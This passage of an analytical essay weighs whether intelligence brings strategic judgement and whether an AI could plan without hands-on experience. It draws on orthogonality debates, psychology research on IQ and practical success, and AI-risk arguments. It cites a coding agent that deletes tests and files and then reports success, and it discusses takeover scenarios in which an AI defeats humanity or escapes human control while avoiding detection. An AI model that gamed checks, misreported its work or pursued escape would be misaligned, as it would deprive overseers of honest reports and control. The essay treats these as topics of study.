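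Strategic planning is also hard to practice. No one can take part in a million elections, and past elections took place under different laws and media. The faster the world changes, the less useful lessons from past experience become, and they can even become harmful.

The same combination still applies to strategy. Long plans have too many branches to search one by one, so a planner has to discard most of them unexamined or think in larger units, such as alliances and markets. Laine argues that both usually depend on experience of how such units tend to behave. A politician who senses that a bill will split the party, and then counts the votes, is working much like the chess player. This suggests that a system with little relevant experience would be handicapped in strategy even if it could reason extremely well, because it couldn't identify which possibilities were worth examining. It also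 suggests that the handicap would shrink if the system could get such experience from records or simulations.

### Would a good strategist question its goals?

If cleverness can serve any end, a very capable AI could pursue a terrible one. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the usual argument for catastrophic risk reaches this conclusion too easily. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

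Müller and Cannon object that "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises. When we imagine a system escaping our control, we think of something like a more intelligent person. They call this general intelligence, and it should include the ability to reflect on one's goals. The claim that an intelligent system could have any goal relies on what they call instrumental intelligence, the ability to find the means to a given end without examining the end. If the premises use the word in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

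Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, and the problem stays more or less the same. A general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. Müller and Cannon call this moving between frames, where a frame is the set of things a problem-solver treats as relevant. A chess program's frame is limited to the game. To become dangerous, the program would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think about those things would never reach the thought that some things matter more than winning. They see no principled reason to allow the first kind of thought and rule out the second.

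Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the system could think about all of this and still keep its goal. Suppose an AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible and considers protecting ecosystems instead. It would judge both goals by the only standard it has, its present goal. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it wouldn't switch. It might do so under special pressure, for example if a stronger AI promised it many paperclips for changing its goal and threatened to destroy it otherwise, but its reason would still be to get more paperclips.

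Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. More intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", an AI that cares only about Go can consider whether keeping promises is better, other things being equal, and correctly conclude that it isn't.

This reply depends, as Häggström acknowledges, on there being no moral truths that would move any sufficiently intelligent mind. For such truths to save us, they would have to exist, be discoverable by a sufficiently intelligent agent, compel that agent to act on them, and favour our survival. Häggström doubts that the first three conditions all hold but doesn't rule it out. He also admits that assuming a stable final goal from the start makes the defence slightly circular.

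I think Häggström has the stronger argument about goals. An agent can move between frames in pursuit of a fixed goal, as the general in Müller and Cannon's own example does. She reconsiders everything about the battle without asking whether her side should be fighting the war.

On strategy, however, Müller and Cannon identify a problem that Häggström's reply does not address, which is how a system that excels within one frame learns to notice that the frame has changed. Häggström says that enough instrumental intelligence is exactly what a paperclip maximiser needs, because instrumental intelligence is by definition good at achieving goals. Like other goal-based definitions, this one does not explain how a system would learn to notice such a change. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without acquiring this ability. The forum essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises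 writers for treating the mere possibility of an intelligent AI with hostile goals as evidence that one is likely. It would be a similar mistake to assume that a highly intelligent system will have good strategic judgement because it could.

### Could more intelligence produce wisdom?

In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) calls the view that wisdom is simply what a sufficiently intelligent system does the "intelligence-completeness thesis". On this view, such a system would look further ahead, consider the people it affects and avoid losses it can't reverse, because these things matter for almost any goal. Chang rejects the thesis but grants that smarter systems handle long horizons better on average.

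There are good reasons to think that greater intelligence would bring practical wisdom. Many of the habits that Johnson and colleagues describe consist of thinking, and more capable systems can do more of it. Ron imagines a few ways to lose an election, while a machine could imagine thousands and check its plan against each. Johnson and colleagues note that human metacognition developed partly to save scarce mental effort, and that machines might reasonably use far more. A machine could also draw on more recorded experience than any human adviser, including memoirs, court records and the histories of failed companies. If much of wisdom is stored experience, and other people's experience counts, a system that has read so widely starts with a large advantage over Aristotle's inexperienced young man.

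Chang's main argument against the thesis is that wisdom, unlike intelligence, involves asking whether anyone should pursue a goal rather than simply accepting it. This difference may matter a great deal for safety, but it has little bearing on strategy, since a strategist can succeed without questioning the goal. In a more relevant example, Chang describes a coding agent that is told to clean up a repository and deletes the tests, removes inconvenient files and reports success. Chang sees this as a failure to question the objective, but it also shows poor judgement about what the project will need later. An agent that makes this mistake while pursuing its own plans will damage them too.

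Chang also observes that sycophancy, invented facts and unsafe use of tools have persisted while language models became much more capable. This is only moderate evidence, because a fault can persist and still become rarer, and sycophancy may survive because training rewards it, whatever the model's intelligence.

A stronger objection is that training may not teach judgement. Johnson and colleagues explain that AI training typically scores a model's output and not the reasoning behind it, so an answer can score well even if the reasoning is poor. A model may learn to sound modest without learning when modesty is appropriate. Aristotle noticed something similar in the young, who "have no conviction" about subjects that rest on experience but "merely use the proper language". Recorded experience is also incomplete, because people rarely write down what seems obvious and winners write more memoirs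 than losers.

More intelligence therefore seems most likely to improve the reflective parts of wisdom, such as imagining how a plan could fail or comparing conflicting advice. It should help less with learning facts about a situation that nobody has recorded. Knowing when to distrust one's own judgement may be the hardest part to learn by thinking alone, because it depends on knowing where that judgement has failed before. A more intelligent system might need fewer examples of past failures, but it would still need some.

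## How far intelligence and strategic judgement come apart in people

Psychologists have measured how well intelligence test scores predict success at many practical tasks. They usually report a correlation, r, which is 0 when two traits have no straight-line relationship and 1 when one predicts the other perfectly. The square of r is the share of variation in one trait that goes along with variation in the other, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters unexplained. Long plans against real opponents are hard to score, so most of the evidence comes instead from ordinary jobs, simulated towns, forecasts of world politics and careers in management.

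### Ordinary jobs

For years the standard estimate of the correlation between intelligence and job performance was 0.51, which Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998. It came from US Employment Service studies that compared workers' test scores with their supervisors' ratings in jobs of medium complexity. The average correlation in the raw data was 0.28. Supervisors' ratings are unreliable, which lowers the measured correlation, and correcting for this raised the figure to 0.36. People who already hold a job also tend to differ less in intelligence than the people who apply for it, which lowers the measured correlation further. Correcting for this "range restriction" raised the figure by 42%, to 0.51.

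Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, reject the second correction. The employers had not used the test to hire anyone, so hiring could have narrowed the range of scores only indirectly, through interviews or other methods that correlate with the test. Those methods would have to correlate at least 0.8 with the test to narrow the range as much as Hunter's correction implies, but the highest correlations Sackett and colleagues could find were about 0.5. Without the correction, and with some European studies added, their estimate is 0.31.

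Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, reply that Hunter calculated the narrowing from the actual spread of scores in each sample. Employers also narrow the spread after hiring, by dismissing weak recruits and promoting strong ones. This is a good reply, but newer data suggest a weaker correlation. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and estimates the correlation at 0.22. Ones and Viswesvaran had suspected that an earlier version of this work drew on an unrepresentative set of studies, and both later co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

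The true figure for ordinary jobs is therefore probably between 0.2 and 0.5. It may be higher for work that resembles strategy. Schmidt and Hunter gave 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs, but that estimate relies on the same disputed correction.

### Running a simulated town

In a study published in 1983, the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner found that intelligence test scores barely predicted how well people ran a simulated town. Each of the 48 participants spent ten simulated years as mayor of the town, Lohhausen. They could change taxes, wages, housing and much else, and more than a thousand variables affected one another. Some mayors made the town prosper and others ruined it. The successful ones asked "why" more often and tested their guesses, while the unsuccessful ones tended to jump from one problem to the next. The results seemed to contradict the view, held by most laypeople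 according to *Problem-Solving and Intelligence* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann, 2020), that the ability to solve complex problems is a defining feature of intelligence.

Another of Dörner's simulations put people in charge of Tanaland, an imaginary region of East Africa. Most of them improved the food supply and medical care, the population grew, and famine followed some years later. They had solved each problem as it came up without considering what the solutions would do together.

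Later research found a stronger link between intelligence and complex problem solving. Stadler, Becker and colleagues (2015), in *Complex problem solving and intelligence*, combined 47 studies with 13,740 participants and found an average correlation of 0.43. The result depended on how researchers measured complex problem solving, and the newest method gave the highest correlations. This method typically replaces the single large simulation with a series of small ones, each with a few controls whose effects the participant has to work out.

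The correlations are higher partly because a series of tasks is a more reliable test. Governing one town once is like an exam with one question, where luck can hide a real difference in ability. But a small system that someone can master in minutes is also more like an intelligence test item than a town. The newer studies show that intelligence helps people work out how an unfamiliar system behaves, but they are weaker evidence that it helps people manage one for years.

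### Forecasting world politics

A strategist also has to predict what other people will do. From 2011 to 2013, an American intelligence research agency measured this skill directly in a forecasting tournament. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) covers 743 volunteers who gave probabilities for events such as Bashar al-Assad remaining president of Syria until a certain date. There were 199 questions over the two years.

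The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A forecaster who gives a 75% chance to an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.53, and the average participant scored 0.30.

Some people were consistently better forecasters than others. For the rest of the tournament, the 100 people who did best on the first 25 questions stayed well ahead of the 100 who did worst. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 with both intelligence and political knowledge, 0.17 with training in probabilistic reasoning, and 0.30 with working in a team. The researchers had assigned the training and teamwork at random.

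The figure for intelligence would probably be higher in the general population, because the volunteers were unusually bright. They did about as well as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a short test of resisting answers that seem obvious but are wrong.

The link between intelligence and forecasting accuracy also weakened over time. Scores on a test of abstract pattern recognition correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions, but only 0.10 on the last 50. Mellers and colleagues had expected this pattern if practice levels out differences in ability, and it gives some support to the idea that intelligence matters most to beginners. Even at the start, the scores accounted for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. The forecasters also only had to make predictions, not act on them or face an opponent who was trying to make them wrong.

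### Is there a separate practical intelligence?

The psychologist Robert Sternberg attributes the gap between test scores and practical success to a second general ability, practical intelligence, which IQ tests miss. He and Richard Wagner measured it through tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how people pick up in a line of work. Their tests describe a situation, such as a new manager trying to win over a difficult department, and ask people to rate several responses. The closer the ratings are to those of successful people in the field, the higher the score. Among 45 executives on a leadership course, tacit knowledge correlated at about 0.6 with performance in management simulations, compared with about 0.4 for IQ, and scores on the two tests were largely unrelated.

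In a 2003 critique, the intelligence researcher Linda Gottfredson argued that a few small, poorly documented studies of five occupations could not establish any general ability. She also accused Sternberg and his colleagues of reporting results selectively and ignoring the large literature in which general intelligence predicts practical performance. Range restriction is also a problem, because executives and students at selective universities vary less in intelligence than the general population. Sternberg defended the theory in a reply, citing the wider body of research behind it.

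Gottfredson is right that this evidence does not establish a second general ability, since someone who knows how to handle a difficult department may have no idea how to handle a parliament. But a strategist needs such knowledge whether or not it reflects a general ability. Sackett and colleagues estimate that tests of knowledge about a particular job have a correlation of 0.40 with performance in it, which is higher than the correlation for intelligence tests. Ones and Viswesvaran are right that intelligence strongly affects how well people acquire such knowledge, but even intelligent people still have to acquire it.

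The psychologist Keith Stanovich distinguishes intelligence from rational thinking. People taking an intelligence test know what the problem is and that they should do their best. In everyday life, they have to notice that there is a problem and that their first answer may be wrong, and Stanovich argues that many intelligent people don't. In one experiment by Stanovich and Richard West, American students were more willing to ban a dangerous German car from American roads than to let Germany ban an equally dangerous American one. Students with high test scores were just as biased as the others. A strategist with this bias would judge a rival's plan more strictly than their own.

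However, intelligence and rational thinking are closely related overall. Stanovich and his colleagues built a broad test of rational thinking, covering probability, scientific reasoning and bias, and found that scores had a correlation of about 0.7 with cognitive ability. More intelligent people reason better in most respects, but intelligence does little to stop them favouring their own side.

### Chief executives and other leaders

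Running a large company is closer to strategic planning than any of these tests is. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used records of 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom later ran companies. The military had tested nearly all of them at 18, long before they had any management experience. It measured their cognitive ability and height, and psychologists interviewed each man and scored traits such as emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility.

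The median chief executive of a large Swedish company, with more than about $1.3 billion in assets, had scored higher than 83% of the population in cognitive ability, which corresponds to an IQ of about 114. He had scored higher than 92% on the psychologists' assessment and was taller than 74%. Fewer than one in five of these executives were in the top 5% for cognitive ability. An American estimate puts 39% of Fortune 500 chief executives in the top 1%, but it infers their ability from the universities they attended, whereas the Swedish figures come from tests.

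Executives with higher intelligence scores ran larger companies and earned more. The relationship was close to linear, with no sign that very high scores were a handicap. But the three traits together explained only about 7% of the variation in company size, 9% of the variation in pay, and almost none of the variation in how executives ran their companies.

These results are weak evidence about strategic skill, because getting a top job also depends on connections, luck and wanting it. Adams and colleagues found that companies led by executives with higher cognitive ability had slightly worse operating results. They suspect that struggling companies look for better leaders. If so, company results are a poor measure of a leader's judgement.

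Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, collected leadership ratings of 379 mid-level managers from their subordinates, colleagues and bosses. They had intelligence scores for 171 of the managers. Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell.

Simonton had predicted a peak of this kind in 1985. In his model, people can follow a leader who is up to one standard deviation (15 points on most IQ scales) more intelligent than they are, while people more intelligent than the leader may challenge him. A leader does best when the first group exceeds the second by as much as possible. If members' intelligence follows a bell curve, a leader 1.2 standard deviations above the average has about 31% of people in the first group and 12% in the second, a margin of 19 percentage points. At two standard deviations, the margin is only 11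 percentage points because fewer people can follow the leader.

The model explains why a very intelligent leader might be unpopular, but it doesn't explain why such a leader would plan badly. Antonakis and colleagues stress that they measured perceptions and that the most intelligent managers may have been objectively effective. They quote an earlier researcher's view that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". According to the University of Lausanne, Antonakis expects a very high IQ to be less of a problem in strategic roles, where people judge leaders mainly by results.

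The evidence for that expectation comes from US presidents, whose estimated intelligence correlates at 0.55 with historians' ratings of their performance. That is a strong correlation, but the sample is about 40 people. Most of them never took an intelligence test, so researchers estimated their intelligence from biographies, and knowing how well a president did in office may have influenced those estimates.

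### Why the best strategists are rarely the most intelligent people

Leaders would be less than brilliant on average even if every extra IQ point helped, so the Swedish figures do not show that intelligence beyond about 115 is of little use to a leader. *Fact and Fiction in Cognitive Ability Testing for Admissions and Hiring Decisions* lists the idea that scores stop mattering above some threshold among five persistent beliefs about ability tests.

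Companies select leaders on several traits at once. From the traits of the men who became chief executives, Adams and colleagues calculated relative weights of 58% for the psychologists' assessment, 31% for cognitive ability and 12% for height. Suppose one man is three standard deviations above average in cognitive ability, with an IQ of 145, and average in the other two traits. His combined score is 0.31 × 3 = 0.93. A second man, also of average height, is one standard deviation above average in cognitive ability and two above on the psychologists' assessment. He scores 0.31 × 1 + 0.58 × 2 = 1.47 and is the stronger candidate, even though each additional IQ point would raise the first man's score.

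The other reason is that extremes come apart. Unless two traits have a perfect correlation, the people who are highest in one are usually not the highest in the other. Suppose that intelligence and strategic skill both follow bell curves, with a correlation r between them. We measure both in standard deviations from the average. For someone with intelligence z,

expected strategic skill = r × z

spread around that expectation = √(1 − r²)

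The table applies this to a person with an IQ of 160, which is four standard deviations above average. About one person in 32,000 scores that high. The first two correlations come from the forecasting tournament and the meta-analysis of complex problem solving, and the last two are for illustration.

| Correlation | Expected strategic skill | Spread | Chance of being at least 3 above average in strategic skill |
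|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.5% |
| 0.43 | 1.72 | 0.90 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.87 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.44 | 92% |

Only about 0.13% of people are that good at strategy. Even with the weakest of these correlations, a genius is about eleven times as likely as the average person to be among them. With a correlation of 0.5, the genius should be a better strategist than about 98% of people, but in a country of ten million adults, more than 200,000 would still be better. With a correlation of 0.9, the genius would probably be one of the best strategists in the country.

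The same arithmetic shows why most top strategists are people of more ordinary intelligence. If intelligence and strategic skill have a correlation of 0.5, someone with an IQ of 130 has about a 1% chance of being at least three standard deviations above average in strategic skill, compared with 12% for someone with an IQ of 160. But there are about 400 people with an IQ of 130 for each person with an IQ of 160, so among exceptional strategists the first group outnumbers the second by about 34 to 1. Someone who looked only at successful strategists could easily miss how much intelligence had helped them.

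### A narrow range of experience and ability

The calculation assumes that the relationship is the same at an IQ of 160 as it is near the average, where nearly all the data come from. There are no such data beyond the human range. A much larger gap in intelligence, like the one between people and dogs, might matter more than these correlations suggest.

The evidence covers an even narrower range of experience. Most of the Swedish conscripts who ran large companies had by then spent decades among colleagues, rivals and bosses, and even the youngest forecasters had grown up bargaining with other people and seeing plans go wrong. A correlation can reflect only differences within the sample. If everyone in it has a lifetime of such experience, the correlation can't show how much that experience helped them, or how well an equally intelligent person or machine would plan without it.

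## Whether reasoning can replace hands-on experience

People who write about AI risk have argued for years over whether a highly intelligent system could plan well without hands-on experience. They have focused mostly on inventing new technology, where success is easier to agree on than in politics or business.

Much of the argument concerns a scenario that Yudkowsky described in 2022. An AI uses what it has read to design a radically new technology, gets unsuspecting people to make the first version, and defeats humanity before anyone can respond. Almost everything has to work the first time, because a series of failures would give people a chance to notice.

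### The case for years of trial and error

Sokolsky (2022), in *Contra EY*, objects that Yudkowsky simply assumes the AI will get everything right without trial and error. The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The plan depends on a technology that nobody has built.
2. Nobody can make such a technology work without many failed attempts.
3. Those attempts happen in the physical world, where an AI has to rely on human hands and human industry.
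4. So the AI would need decades, and people would have time to stop it.

The evidence that failed attempts are necessary comes from history. Engineers have sometimes worked very fast when they could build on decades of earlier work. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War, and Moderna made the first batch of its COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists had sequenced the virus. Projects with little to build on took much longer. The Wright brothers needed four years to build a working aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. Submarines took 63 years to get from a working prototype to sinking a warship, and mRNA vaccines took 36 years to get from the laboratory to mass production. Sokolsky concludes that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without human labour.

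mRNA vaccines appear on both the fast list and the slow one. Moderna could work in days because other people had already spent decades on the problem, which supports Sokolsky's view that new fields are slow. But Moderna's scientists did not have to repeat those decades, because they could read the results. An AI could read them too, so it matters how much of what a new technology requires is already on record.

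Sokolsky uses the example of a pencil to show how much an AI would depend on human industry. Making one takes loggers, miners, railways, ships and power stations, and the work of tens of millions of people. An AI that wanted to outlive humanity would have to replace all of them first. Sokolsky also quotes a commenter who points out that no factory on Earth runs entirely without people, and that switching a factory to a new product requires physical changes. Even with the right machinery in place, making a new computer chip from raw materials takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks. A cleverer manager could shorten that time but not eliminate it.

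The 30-year estimate is the weakest part of the argument. Another commenter observed that inventions often waited for decades because few people were working on them or suitable materials did not exist yet. Making a few pencils is also much easier than running a pencil industry, and some dangerous plans might need only a small quantity of a new technology. A third commenter agreed that an AI would need a lot of trial and error to develop a major new technology, but doubted that it would be as slow as people. It could probably work much faster than human researchers if people cooperated with it, but might lose much of that advantage if it had to work in secret.

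### What practice adds for someone who knows the rules

Ruthenis (2023), in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, rejects the premise that new technology always takes many failed attempts. The argument starts with a toy model of a heuristic, or rule of thumb. A heuristic is a record that, in a certain environment and with a certain goal, a certain action tends to succeed. To work out which action that is, a planner needs to know the structure of the environment and the goal. Ruthenis asks what else practice could add, and answers that it adds nothing. In symbols,

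P(h | E, G, T) = P(h | E, G)

where h is the heuristic, E is the structure of the environment, G is the goal and T is a set of practice runs. For a planner that already knows E and G, the practice runs don't change how likely it is that h is the right rule.

Ruthenis illustrates this with tic-tac-toe. Suppose you forget the game and someone explains the rules again. You will see at once, without playing a game, that the centre is a good place to start because it keeps the most options open. We can check this by counting the ways to get three in a row. There are eight, and the centre square belongs to four of them, each corner to three, and each of the other squares to two.

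Ruthenis gives two reasons why practice seems indispensable. In most real situations we don't know the rules in advance, and trying things out is the easiest way to discover them. Human brains are also much better at fast, habitual responses than at slow, abstract reasoning, which is useless in a fistfight. A superintelligent machine would have far more capacity for abstract reasoning, so Ruthenis expects it to succeed on its first try in fields that its training never covered, including social manipulation.

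The toy model is correct about information, but it ignores the computation needed to use it. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but nobody can work out the best opening move from them. AlphaZero started with only the rules and became superhuman by playing against itself for several hours. It needed practice, but not contact with the outside world. A system that knows the structure of a domain well enough to simulate it can practise as fast as its hardware allows, without anyone seeing its mistakes.

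### When nobody knows the structure

The main objection in the comments on Ruthenis's essay is that the toy model assumes planners already know the structure of their environment. People who stress experience agree that theory is useful, but they claim that outside mathematics and computer science, planners have to learn this structure through some contact with reality. The commenter who made this objection also pointed out that the essay gives no example of a major engineering breakthrough achieved without such contact.

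Ruthenis conceded that the essay should have dealt with this case, but replied that contact with reality doesn't have to mean practice at the task itself. Engineers could learn the relevant physics from small experiments, many of which would not involve rockets, and then build a rocket that works the first time without launching a series of full-size prototypes. People rarely work this way because it costs too much, but Ruthenis thinks it is possible.

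After this reply, Ruthenis no longer has to defend invention without any experiments, nor do critics have to defend the need for full-scale rehearsals. They still disagree about how many experiments an AI would need, of what kind, and how easily people would notice them. One critic described the difference as compressing 500 years of research into five weeks or into 50 years, which would produce the same technology but give people very different chances of stopping it.

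Another commenter doubted that small experiments would be enough in complicated domains. Nobody can simulate a rocket engine or an economy from the basic laws of physics, so planners need simplified models, and most experiments test which simplifications are safe. Newton's equations describe the planets very well because planetary motion is simple, but the commenter saw no comparable simplification for the stock market or global politics. If that is right, a strategist can't rely on knowing the basic laws and needs to know about particular institutions and people.

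Ruthenis had a better answer to a related objection about precision, arguing that if physical measurements are too imprecise for a design to be possible, trial and error can't make it possible either. However, trial and error can sometimes succeed where prediction fails. For example, a workshop that can't predict which of ten parts will work can make and test all ten, then keep the one that works.

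### Three frames of a falling apple

Ruthenis's reply also depends on how much a planner can learn from existing data. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) defends a very optimistic view. In a world where the average IQ is 140, astronomers notice stars flickering in a pattern that carries one bit (a yes-or-no answer) per second. After about a month and a half they have 4,194,304 bits, which form a single picture of another universe. The next picture arrives ten years later. By the third, people have worked out much of that universe's physics. Eventually they outwit the beings who sent the message, who think so slowly that only three of their days pass during the whole contest.

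The people in the story stand for a superintelligence, and the slow aliens stand for us. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of the evidence available to him. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can infer from data. On average, one more bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and repeated or irrelevant information eliminates none. But he argues that this limit is far beyond anything people have achieved.

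The story also shows that extra intelligence lets people learn more from each picture, but they still have to wait for the next one. After the first picture, the best minds on the planet spend ten years on the problem and are left with two main theories. The first 128 bits of the second picture, which take about two minutes to arrive, clearly favour one. The third picture then forces a major revision.

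In a 2023 essay, the computational physicist who writes as titotal agrees that a superintelligence could learn a lot from the first few frames of a video of a falling apple, such as that objects exist, that space has three dimensions and that the apple accelerates. Each later frame adds less, and by frame 21 the system already knows almost everything it can learn from the video.

The missing information concerns what causes the acceleration. According to Newton, any two masses attract each other. But two apples that fall side by side don't visibly move together, so the video seems to count against the theory. If each apple weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the attraction between them is

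F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

A gentle breeze pushes an apple with about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times as much. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the system would have to suppose that an object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple lies outside the picture. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on things, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

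Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a room, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure that kept out draughts. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from telescopes and a solar eclipse. titotal also reveals that the essay's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer-generated, so neither theory of gravity played any part in making them.

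The two writers disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky claims only that the ideal reasoner would consider general relativity, and titotal objects that considering a theory isn't enough to use it. An inventor or a strategist has to choose which theory to act on. In practice any AI can look up general relativity, so the example matters mainly for titotal's principle that observations have to be "fit for purpose". A strategist could read a thousand press releases from a rival company without learning whether the company is about to cut its prices.

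### Counting the experiments

We can use Yudkowsky's limit to calculate how many experiments intelligence can replace. Suppose an AI is trying to win a contract from a large organisation, and the right approach depends on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the finance director can veto the purchase. If yes and no are equally likely for each fact and the facts are independent, all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations are equally likely.

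Suppose also that public documents contain 7 bits of relevant information. A perfect reasoner will extract all of it and be left with

1,024 / 2⁷ = 8 combinations

All eight possibilities fit the documents equally well, so the AI cannot work out which is right by thinking longer. It can either guess, with a one-in-eight chance of being right, or gather more information.

If the AI designs its tests well, each one will rule out half of the remaining combinations, so three tests are enough (8 / 2³ = 1). Here it could simply find out the three missing facts. A clumsier planner might instead try approaches that each work for only one combination, one at a time. That could take up to seven attempts, and 4.4 on average.

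The table compares planners that get different amounts of information from the same documents.

| Bits extracted from the documents | Combinations left | Tests needed if each one halves the list | Most tests needed if trying one combination at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 10 | 1,023 |
| 4 | 64 | 6 | 63 |
| 7 | 8 | 3 | 7 |

A more intelligent planner learns more from the documents and also designs better tests. A planner that extracts 4 bits and tries one combination at a time may need 63 attempts, while an ideal planner needs three. If each test takes a month, the first planner may need more than five years and the ideal planner three months. The ideal planner could finish in one month, because in this example it can check the three facts at the same time. But it can't avoid testing altogether, however intelligent it is.

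The real number could be higher or lower. If one test result in ten is wrong, each test provides only about 0.53 bits, and even an ideal planner will need about six tests or more to be almost certain. But a planner doesn't always need to know everything. If an approach would work whether or not the finance director has a veto, the planner doesn't need to find out. A commenter on Sokolsky's essay suggested that an AI inventor would do the same by building its designs from parts whose behaviour it could predict.

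A planner can also skip the tests and take a chance. An approach that works for six of the eight combinations has a 75% chance of success. A company bidding for a contract might accept those odds, but they are much less attractive to an AI that has only one chance to escape human control, particularly if its plan includes several such gambles. Five independent steps with a 75% chance each would all succeed only about 24% of the time.

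### AlphaFold and other people's experiments

The best-known example in this debate is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its chemical building blocks. Before its success in 2020, some of Yudkowsky's critics had doubted that even a superintelligence could make such predictions without enormous computers. Ruthenis argues that because AlphaFold learned from data scientists already had, the data must have contained most of the answer, which people had failed to find. Ruthenis thinks existing data may also contain most of what is needed to develop the technologies in takeover scenarios, even though people haven't found it.

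Sokolsky had already argued that predicting a protein's shape is much less than designing a working machine. The 2020 version of AlphaFold predicted one stable shape for each protein, although proteins move and change shape with their surroundings. It also couldn't handle groups of proteins or the other molecules that bind to them. A commenter objected that this was like judging the future of language models by the first one. The commenter was soon right about some of these limits, because AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with one another and with many other kinds of molecule.

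AlphaFold is strong evidence that a machine can find patterns in existing data that experts have missed. It is weaker evidence that a machine can do without experiments, because laboratories had spent decades measuring the protein structures in its training data. Its developers could also test its predictions against measured structures that it had not seen.

Few strategic problems offer a record like the one AlphaFold learned from. There are many records of companies, elections and wars, but they don't describe the same kind of object over and over, and they rarely show what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. There are no records of an AI taking power from an alert human civilization. AlphaFold's success should therefore make us expect surprisingly good performance wherever there is a large, consistent record, but it gives us much less reason to expect this where the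 record is thin.

### Simulations also need real data

If a system can't experiment in the world, it might be able to experiment in a simulation. The journalist Timothy Lee, in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, argues that accurate simulation takes a lot of real-world data. In a discussion with readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, he gives the example of a rocket launch. Nobody will ever simulate one atom by atom, so every simulation relies on simplifying assumptions. The only way to check these assumptions is to launch a real rocket and compare the results. Even a perfect simulation could mislead the engineers if a supplier had sent them the wrong specifications for a part.

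One reader answered that past data can replace new tests. Engineers get even a new skyscraper design right the first time, without building several that collapse, because they understand how buildings behave. The reader also asked why, if more data can reduce the number of tests from ten to one, it could never reduce the number to zero.

Reasoning can sometimes replace hands-on experience. In the contract example, documents containing all 10 bits would make every test unnecessary. Skyscrapers are similar because builders have a long record of how steel, concrete, wind and earthquakes behave, and engineers understand how a new tower differs from old ones. For the same reason, an AI could probably register a company or write a standard contract without rehearsal. The further a plan departs from anything on record, the more hands-on testing it needs, as the first aeroplane did.

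Much of the information a strategist lacks is inside other people's organisations. Another contributor to the discussion at Understanding AI noted that important knowledge is usually spread in small pieces across a company or an industry, and that workers often can't put it into words. An AI could ask them, but if a stranger asks many employees oddly specific questions, the company may well realise what is happening and tell its staff not to answer.

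### When experience teaches and when it doesn't

People also don't reliably learn the right lessons from experience. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied the successes of experts such as firefighters. They worked together to find out why their results were so different. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agree that people develop skilled intuition only when their environment contains regular patterns and they have enough opportunity to learn those patterns through practice and good feedback.

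Chess satisfies both conditions, and so do firefighting and nursing to a large extent. The stock market doesn't, because share prices already reflect most of what anyone could use to predict them. In some environments, people even learn false lessons from experience. In the early 20th century, a physician often had hunches that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

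Strategy falls somewhere in between. Sotala cites Kahneman and Klein's view that poker and war are uncertain but still reward skill, since good moves reliably improve the odds. In long-term political forecasting, however, experienced experts have done no better than people who read newspapers. An AI without their experience is therefore at little disadvantage in predicting the distant future, but at more of one in conducting a campaign or a negotiation, where people get quicker feedback.

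Sotala also describes how a careful reasoner can make up for a lack of experience. The superforecasters, the best amateurs in the forecasting tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied, had no special knowledge of most of the topics. One of them, Bill Flack, had to estimate whether investigators would find traces of the poison polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. He first read about polonium testing to find out whether traces could survive for years. Then he listed the ways polonium could have got there, including poisoning by Israel, poisoning by a Palestinian rival and later contamination by someone trying to frame Israel, and looked into how likely each was.

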